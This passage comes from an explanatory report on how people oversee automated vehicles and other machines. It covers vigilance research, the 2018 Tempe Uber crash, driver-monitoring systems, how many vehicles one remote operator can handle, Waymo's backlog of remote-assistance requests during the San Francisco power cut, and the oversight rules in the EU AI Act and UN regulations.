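| Fourth | 93.8% | 1.11 | 2.1% |

The share of hazards missed rose from 1.3% to 6.2%, but a car at 100 km/h would travel only about 2.4 metres further during the slower response. Excluding variation explained by other factors, time on task accounted for 13% of the variation in detection and 15% in response time (partial η² of 0.13 and 0.15). The change in false alarms was not statistically significant.

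Mishler and Chen also used the experiment to compare the two theories. One group only watched for hazards. Another also heard eight simple general-knowledge questions during the drive, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A third heard eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph. The general-knowledge questions raised detection from 94.5% to 98.0%. The road questions made no difference to detection, and neither type significantly changed response times or reported workload.

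Neither theory predicts this pattern. Sensitivity fell and the threshold rose, so Mishler and Chen conclude that both overload and underload contribute. They suggest that any question makes people more alert, but a question about the road also competes for their visual attention, and the two effects cancel out. This is reasonable, though an explanation that combines opposite effects can fit almost any result. The questions never coincided with a hazard, so the experiment can't show how much a question would interfere with responding to one, and it doesn't support reading messages on a phone.

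In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on real roads, both manually and with partial automation. Over eight consecutive periods, performance on a detection task declined more with the automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attribute to the design of its interface, but the cars also differed in many other ways.

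Measurements of brain activity are less consistent. In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) recorded 28 people in a simulator during an hour of manual driving and an hour of automated driving. In the automated drive, people showed more signs of fatigue in their brain signals and had their eyes closed for more of the time. Both measures rose over time in both drives. But in *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot*, McDonnell and colleagues (2021) found no such difference in brain signals between manual and partially automated driving on real highways. Real traffic may keep people more alert than a simulator does.

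This is part of the broader objection that laboratory vigilance tasks are unlike driving. In *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) listed 18 features of the classic experiments, such as an isolated person, rare signals and a prolonged task, and looked for them in 69 tasks from research on driver vigilance. Tasks that were part of normal driving shared an average of 36% of the features, but they may have shared more, because the publications left 46% unspecified. The comparison is therefore at least as much evidence of poor reporting as of a real difference.

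The unrealistically high rate of hazards is a more serious problem. The students in Mishler and Chen's experiment saw one every 40 seconds. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one automated car that needed its driver every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two to four hours at 65 mph. An ordinary laboratory experiment with hazards that rare wouldn't produce enough of them to measure a detection rate. The experiments establish that detection declines with time, but their percentages shouldn't be used in a safety calculation for a real car.

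### Complacency and automation bias

Unlike the vigilance decrement, which affects people who are trying to watch, *automation complacency* is watching too little, usually because the machine has worked well so far. It is an extreme form of what Meyer called reliance, which is trusting that nothing is wrong while the alarm system is silent.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people perform two manual tasks while an automatic system monitored simulated engines. People detected 82% of the system's failures when its reliability alternated between high and low, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. People whose only task was to watch the engines detected nearly all of the failures. Complacency therefore seems to be partly a decision about where to direct limited attention, which is sensible as long as the system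 works.

*Automation bias* means using a machine's verdict in place of one's own checks. It leads people to miss an event because the machine did not report it, or to take a wrong action because the machine recommended it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, observed both errors in a simulated flight task. Students with an automatic aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, although their instruments showed these events and they knew the instruments were accurate. Students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it 65% of the time.

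### How long does it take to take over?

Even a driver who notices the failure needs time to act. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 75 metres in that time. The averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they were holding a phone or another device, and faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, or when the alert included a sound or vibration.

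A time budget based on the average response time may be too short for about half of drivers. Zhang and colleagues also found that response times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a designer who allows only for the average will give many slow responders too little time.

These take-over times are usually measured up to the moment the driver first brakes, steers or touches the controls, which can come before the driver understands the situation. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering was stable again. A driver can therefore have a short take-over time and still steer into the wrong lane because, in terms of the six links, the action began before the decision was finished.

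### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds:

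| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | looking down |
| 5.2 | laser scanner classifies her as an unknown object, assumed to be stationary | looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | label switches between vehicle and unknown object | looking down |
| 2.6 | label changes to bicycle, predicted to stay out of the car's path | looking down |
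| 1.5 | label changes to unknown object, now partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around it | looking down |
| 1.2 | label changes to bicycle, fully in the path; too late to steer around; system suppresses braking for 1 second | looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | alert sounds and system plans a gradual slowdown | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | operator's steering switches the system off | turns the wheel |
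| 0 | impact at 39 mph | brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator. After that, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

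A rough calculation shows how much this rule increased the impact speed. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If the brakes had immediately delivered the system's maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph instead of 39. Real brakes need time to build up force, and the software also limited how quickly that force could increase, so the actual reduction in speed would have been smaller.

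The alert did not help, because the operator was already looking at the road when it sounded. A consistency check that counted changes in the label could have triggered an alert earlier, since the label had changed several times by 2.7 seconds before impact. The car needed about 22 metres to stop under full braking, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at the speed it was travelling, so an alert at that point would have left the operator around 1.6 seconds to look up and brake. That is less than the average take-over time, though late braking would still have reduced the force of the impact. Such a check might also sound for many harmless objects, and Uber would have had to test how often.

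The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The car's operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel more than half a kilometre.

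The NTSB names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and calls it a typical effect of automation complacency. The record fits complacency much better than the vigilance decrement, because she was not trying to watch and gradually failing. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Presumably, looking away had no consequences on her earlier trips.

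Uber had also removed most of the other protections. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two operators. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

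After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's braking, and phased out the suppression. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is less impressive because the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

### Monitoring the driver

Uber also installed a camera system that detects when an operator looks away from the road for several seconds, alerts the operator, and sends a report to a supervisor. Many cars on sale now have a similar system.

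The older method of monitoring drivers measures *steering torque*, the twisting force that a hand puts on the wheel. A driver who is watching the road but holding the wheel lightly can therefore get a warning, while a weight hung on the wheel may prevent warnings even if the driver is asleep. Some cars have touch sensors in the rim, which solve the problem of a light grip. Camera systems use infrared light to track the driver's head, and often the eyes, to measure where the driver is looking. Sunglasses or a covered lens can defeat some of these systems.

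If the driver doesn't respond, the system typically shows a message on the dashboard, then adds a sound or a vibration, and finally slows the car or prevents the driver from using the automation again.

The American Automobile Association tested four cars in 2022 and found that camera systems warned a distracted driver about 50 seconds sooner than steering-based ones, or nearly a mile sooner at 65 mph. A good system needs more than cameras, however. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards of 14 partially automated systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The ratings covered the timing of alerts and other safeguards as well as the detection of distraction, so a system rated poor may still have detected where the driver was looking.

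Drivers also learn how to keep the monitor's warnings from escalating. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, but they also did other things more often as the weeks went by. The study is small, but it shows why a company can't use a fall in warnings as proof that its drivers are watching the road.

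### The Tesla recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States because the controls on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021, after several cars using it crashed into stopped emergency vehicles. The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

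NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse played an apparent role. At the same time, it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update had crashed too. It also noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could reverse it. Consumer Reports found that the updated Autopilot still worked when a tester covered the camera inside the car.

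In October 2025, after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane, NHTSA opened a separate investigation of Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million cars. Among other things, the regulator planned to examine whether drivers had any warning of what the car was about to do and enough time to respond. This is a better question than whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, because even an attentive driver needs time to recognise that the car is not going to stop.

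### Do eyes on the road show attention?

A camera could have detected the Tempe operator's distraction many times before the crash, but it would have more trouble detecting a problem with a driver who looks at the hazard and does nothing.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes before it failed to react to a stationary car or a garbage bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still hit the object while looking at it. Telling them about the system's limits beforehand did not prevent this. The researchers conclude that drivers have to both look at the threat and understand that they need to act.

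The result supports using cameras to detect drivers who are looking away, but it does not support treating all other drivers as ready to take over. A more direct check would be to ask a question that only an attentive driver could answer. Mishler and Chen's road questions were close to this, but they did not improve detection. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that brain signals might reveal fatigue earlier than the eyes do, but a wide-awake driver can still expect the car to brake. Until a monitor can measure what a driver expects, the car needs automatic emergency braking that works even when the driver is watching and does nothing.

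## How many machines can one person oversee?

A driver watching only one car can still miss a hazard. But companies with fleets of driverless cars or drones want each person to oversee many machines, because a fleet that needs one person per machine saves little labour. The number a person can manage depends mainly on how often each machine needs help and how long the help takes.

### The fan-out formula

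Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich turned this into a formula in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). *Neglect time* is how long a machine works acceptably while nobody attends to it. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. The *fan-out* is the number of machines one person can keep working:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

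Suppose a drone flies for 9 minutes between problems, and each problem takes the operator 1 minute. While the first drone flies by itself, the operator can spend a minute on each of nine others and then return to the first, so the fan-out is 10.

False alarms lower the fan-out because each one takes the operator's time. The monitor that raised 4.8 false alarms per eight-hour shift interrupts the operator once every 100 minutes. If each check takes a minute, the fan-out is 101, but an operator with 101 such machines would spend the entire shift on false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate would roughly double the fan-out.

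The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the machines need help one at a time. In practice, two drones will sometimes need help at once, and one has to wait. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), queueing theory gives an average wait of about 2 minutes per request for help when an operator has ten drones, and about half a minute when the operator has five.

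Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait while the operator works out where it is and what it was doing, or because the operator hasn't realised that it needs help. If each of these three delays averages half a minute, the fan-out in the example falls from 10 to 9/2.5 + 1 = 4.6.

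In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations of unmanned aircraft, accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number one person could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The reduction was still 36% when the aircraft were automated enough to need the operator only for exceptions. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people who rarely intervene in a process know less about its current state.

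### Five cars or three

Estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a study from Coventry University, attributes much of this disagreement to experiments that mixed watching the vehicles with helping them. How long the help took affected the estimates.

The Coventry researchers asked 24 participants to monitor between three and nine simulated vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry. When a vehicle seemed to need help, the participant passed it to a separate operator, so the study tested only monitoring. Participants understood the situation best with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. They could manage nine for a short time without a significant drop in performance.

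Participants with only three vehicles tended to micromanage. They often misjudged which situations needed help and handed vehicles over unnecessarily. The fan-out formula would not predict this, because it treats spare time as harmless. This probably happened because people with few vehicles have time to worry about each stop, much as Bogg and Birrell's participants intervened more the longer a vehicle stood still.

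The two Coventry experiments have very similar set-ups and the same number of participants, so they may share data and shouldn't count as independent support for each other. With 24 participants, the lack of a significant drop at nine vehicles is weak evidence that there was none. Five to seven vehicles is a reasonable starting point for a supervisor who watches continuously and can pass every problem to somebody else, but a supervisor who also has to solve the problems will manage fewer.

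### Pools of assistants

Driverless taxi companies avoid this limit by having nobody watch the cars continuously. Waymo told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter that it has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. This is about 43 vehicles per agent, several times what the Coventry participants could handle, but these agents only answer requests.

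The ratio of vehicles to agents is a poor guide to whether there are enough agents. An agent responsible for 43 vehicles would have about 21 minutes of work per hour if each vehicle sent one 30-second request an hour, but more than two hours of work per hour if each sent one every ten minutes.

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for their request rates, and none disclosed them, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the rate a trade secret, although the company confirmed in its letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many agents it needs. May Mobility argued that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. This argument has some merit, since Waymo's cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and another company's cars may not. But a company could publish its definition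 of a request along with the rate.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This shows that the reasons for requests have changed, but not whether the total number rose or fell.

Waymo's published figures imply an upper limit on how often its agents can answer requests from the cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so there is about one agent-hour for every 340 miles. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents worked without a break, they could answer at most one request every 2.8 miles. The real rate must be lower, perhaps much lower, because agents also need idle time and some of them deal with collisions and towing.

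By September 2026 the fleet had grown to more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (RTTNews, 2026). There seems to be no newer public figure for the number of agents. If there were still 70, there would be about 57 vehicles per agent, but Waymo says software improvements have reduced the number of requests per mile.

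### Network delay and response time

Markey's office paid particular attention to *latency*, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the agent. The table gives the one-way latencies from its report in milliseconds, with a dash where the report has no figure.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 | – |
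| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

These delays are only a small part of the time a car waits for an answer:

response time = wait for a free agent + network delay in both directions + time to look and answer

The network adds half a second to the response time of an agent abroad. If the agent takes 30 seconds to look and answer, this delay is under 2% of the total response time. Moving the agent to the United States would save a fifth of a second, while a shortage of agents can add many minutes.

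Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that neither research nor a federal standard has established a limit for remote assistance. The distinction matters most for Tesla, whose agents can sometimes drive a car themselves, at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla is one of the two companies that gave no latency figure.

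The report also discusses whether latency could explain the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. This seems unlikely, because the signals had been on long enough for three other cars to pass the bus.

Waymo's average response time of "a matter of seconds" does not rule out long waits. If one request in 1,000 took 20 minutes to answer, the average would rise by only 1.2 seconds.

### When the requests come together

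An example with invented rates shows how a pool that usually has more than half its agents free can still run out. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each send one request an hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each request. The requests create 25 hours of work every hour, so on average 25 of the 70 agents are busy.

If the vehicles send their requests independently, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of about 5, the square root of 25. The chance that all 70 will be busy at once is then practically zero, so a manager could easily conclude that the company has too many agents.

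Suppose the traffic lights then fail in an area where 1,000 of the vehicles are driving. Each of these vehicles now sends six requests an hour, while the other 2,000 still send one. Every request now takes 60 seconds.

- Requests: 1,000 × 6 + 2,000 × 1 = 8,000 an hour
- Capacity: 70 × 60 = 4,200 an hour
- Growth of the backlog: 8,000 − 4,200 = 3,800 an hour

After ten minutes, more than 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about nine minutes for an agent. The company would need 134 agents just to keep up.

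The backlog would level off below 3,800, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. If no car resolves its own question and agents answer in order of arrival, roughly 940 cars would be standing still at that point, each for about 13 minutes per request. More than a third of them would be outside the blackout, where the traffic lights work, because all the cars share the same agents.

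Staffing for average demand works only if requests are independent. That is a fair assumption for misplaced traffic cones, which different cars meet at different times. It fails when a single cause, such as a power cut, a flood or a bank of fog, triggers the monitors of many vehicles at once. A company therefore needs to estimate how many vehicles one event could affect and how long its agents would need to answer them all.

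### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that they may proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company says a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers contributed to congestion.

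Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, replied with records from its emergency services in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
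| about 2:20 p.m. | firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| about 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| about 5 p.m. | confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | an ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
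| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | the city receives more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. Staff or others had to collect it after the rest, which SFMTA takes to mean up to 64 times. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark signals and that some cars were stuck in traffic, so the figures don't show how many stops the backlog caused.

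Waymo's account is plausible, but it leaves out the number of requests, the number of agents on duty that evening and the longest wait. If all 829 cars had sent a request at the same moment and each answer had taken a minute, even a full pool of 70 free agents would have left some cars standing in the road, the last of them for about 12 minutes.

A backlog may not have been the only cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and more agents would not help a car that can't reach them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, though he labels this speculation. The car at the substation also blocked the firefighters more than two hours before the surge that Waymo describes.

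### The second queue

Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. SFMTA reports that between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder hotline and spent over two and a half hours on them, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. That day, they were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

At a later city hearing, Waymo apologised and said that the surge had delayed both its remote assistance and its answers on the hotline, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. The hotline should have been the backup for cars that remote assistance couldn't move, but the power cut increased demand for both, so the backup was delayed just when the city needed it. Six months earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text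 message.

SFMTA found 42 reported robotaxi incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. In one, a public transport vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. The city's records probably undercount the disruption, because emergency staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

### What would prevent another backlog?

To address the surge, Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase and lets them mark a region as having a blackout. Cars in that region then have more information and send fewer requests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment, when its fleet was smaller.

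An alert for a surge in requests should be easy to get right. In the invented example, requests jump from 50 a minute to about 133, while chance alone would rarely move them by more than 20, so software could detect the change within a minute or two. Acting on the alert quickly is harder. Waymo took almost an hour from the start of the surge to suspend its service. By then the suspension could not prevent the jams, because the cars still had to find somewhere to park or drive back through the same streets.

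Marking the region is the better remedy because it removes requests instead of answering them faster. In the example, if the affected cars sent two requests an hour instead of six, the total would be 4,000, just within the pool's capacity. With so little slack, some waits would still be long. Marking also works only for causes that somebody has anticipated. A blackout marker would not resolve questions about rubble, closed bridges and people in the road after an earthquake. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

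In the same article, Missy Cummings, who wrote the waiting-time paper with Mitchell, calls for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Reserve agents would help if they were trained for the task and could start within minutes, but a company would have to pay for people it almost never needs. Waymo can already move work between its four centres, which protects it if one fails but adds no capacity when all four serve the same overloaded pool.

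Zoox's letter to Markey says the company monitors how busy its agents are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more agents or transfer work to another centre. Reducing the number of robotaxis keeps demand to a level the agents on duty can handle, but as events in San Francisco showed, it has to happen before the cars are stuck.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith warns that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make delays keep growing beyond what the shortage of agents alone would cause. Photographs of the outage showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If the first car in a line of ten sent its request last, a first-come, first-served system would answer the nine cars stuck behind it before answering it. An agent who could see the whole line on a map would start with the front car.

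### Later stoppages

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. Local media reported that some passengers were trapped for nearly two hours, and the police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*), so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stopped.

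凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published a hundred days later, gives a more specific cause. It says the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions and says the emergency button and phone in the cars brought no effective help. The column's explanation of the cause is not an official finding, but if it is right, the common cause was a failure of the link between the cars and the remote agents, and no number of agents could have helped. Each car would have needed to be able to reach the roadside on its own. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and had restored them by July.

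Waymo's cars added to another jam in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks show. Dozens were stranded in heavy traffic, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). At one junction, a line of Waymo cars waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers slowly realised that the cars weren't moving and overtook them one by one.

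Waymo attributed the disruption to extreme congestion, and there is no public evidence of a backlog of requests that night. The cars may not have sent any. A car's software can classify a stationary robotaxi ahead as ordinary traffic, and waiting behind it is then the correct behaviour. Somebody responsible for the whole street could have seen the problem, but none of the remote agents would have been looking without a request.

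## What do laws and standards require of human oversight?

Companies that run driverless taxis have mostly decided for themselves how many agents to employ, what the agents see and how long a car may wait for an answer. Laws on human oversight are beginning to limit this freedom, but few set numerical requirements.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. A person who approves everything without looking would not satisfy Article 14. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which concerns whether a person took part in a decision at all.

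The main duty falls on the *provider*, the company that develops the system. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, in clauses (a) to (e). The examples in the table are for a nurse who oversees an artificial pancreas in a hospital.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Possible interface feature |
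|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | a message that the glucose forecast is unreliable |
| (b) | remain aware of automation bias | a reminder that a recommended dose can be wrong |
| (c) | interpret the output correctly | a forecast shown with its range |
| (d) | disregard, override or reverse the output | a button to refuse or change a dose |
| (e) | intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | a button that restores a fixed background flow |

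Clause (a) comes closest to requiring a run-time monitor, because a nurse can't tell that a forecast has become unreliable unless the screen shows it. Under clause (d), the nurse needs a chance to refuse a dose before the pump delivers it, because delivered insulin can't be taken back. Clause (e) requires more than a power switch, since cutting off all insulin could harm a patient whose glucose is high.

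Clause (b) is the weakest. A provider could try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual, but in the test-track study described earlier, telling drivers about the car's limits did not stop them from hitting the object. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the clause focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a hospital can cause it by giving one nurse thirty pumps to oversee, even if the manual is good.

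Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that the list also leaves a gap, because it covers understanding a system's output but not its input. An operator who correctly reads "no obstacle" still needs to see the foggy image that output was based on.

Article 14 sets no response time, no limit on false alarms and no maximum number of machines per person, whereas the alarm standards for industrial plants do set target rates. Its only numerical requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. A second opinion might also have helped in Austin, but the Act does not require one when a vehicle sends a query about a school bus.

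The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so a patient who wears an artificial pancreas at home has no deployer with a duty to provide training and depends on what the provider built into the device.

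Technical standards are supposed to define "effectively" in terms engineers can check. Sterz and colleagues note that meeting such a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, so a court would still have to decide in a dispute whether the oversight was effective. They consider Article 14 too vague to settle this in specific cases.

### Which machines, and from when

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, mainly because the technical standards were late. It was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as the safety software of an electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

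Article 14 does not apply to many physical machines. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under Section A, but only a few articles apply to those under Section B, and Article 14 is not among them. Section B contains the laws on motor vehicles and aviation, and the Omnibus moved machinery there.

| Machine | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
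|---|---|
| Safety software for electricity supply | yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Artificial pancreas (medical device, Section A) | yes, from 2 August 2028, if high-risk |
| Factory robot (machinery, Section B) | no, but machinery law must reflect its requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Car or lorry (Section B) | no, vehicle law applies |
| Delivery drone (Section B) | no, aviation law applies |

When the European Commission writes detailed rules for cars and drones, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including those in Article 14. This duty is weaker than the one for machinery, and the Omnibus says only that such requirements will enter the sectoral laws "in due course". The Commission can also relax individual requirements for Section A products, including medical devices, where the laws covering those products already give equivalent protection.

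A company that has sold at least one unit of a model before the start date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An artificial pancreas launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying with Article 14.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a *safety component*, the kind of part that can make a product's AI high-risk. The definition now covers components meant to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, as well as those whose failure endangers people. A learned run-time monitor would seem to qualify on both grounds, in which case the nurse might need a way to oversee the monitor as well as the pump.

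### Ten seconds to take over

The rules for vehicles are more specific. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway and the driver may look away but must be ready to take over. Amendments in 2022 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, the procedure is as follows:

1. The car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over, and keeps driving.
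2. If the driver does not respond, the demand becomes more intense after at most 4 seconds.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over.

After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

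At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds, then another 160 metres if it brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². Ten seconds is much longer than the average take-over time of 2.7 seconds, but well short of the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers in a simulator needed before their steering was stable again. The regulation gives most drivers enough time to take hold of the wheel, but not necessarily enough to understand the traffic around them.

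The car must also check that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the car's controls. This would identify a sleeping driver but could miss one who is absorbed in a film and still blinking.

UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance systems, with which the driver remains responsible at all times. The system must detect whether the driver is still engaged. If the driver looks away for about 5 seconds, it must warn them, strengthen the warning if they ignore it, and eventually stop the car. The Tempe operator's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and would have set off several warnings under such a rule. The rule would not have helped the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

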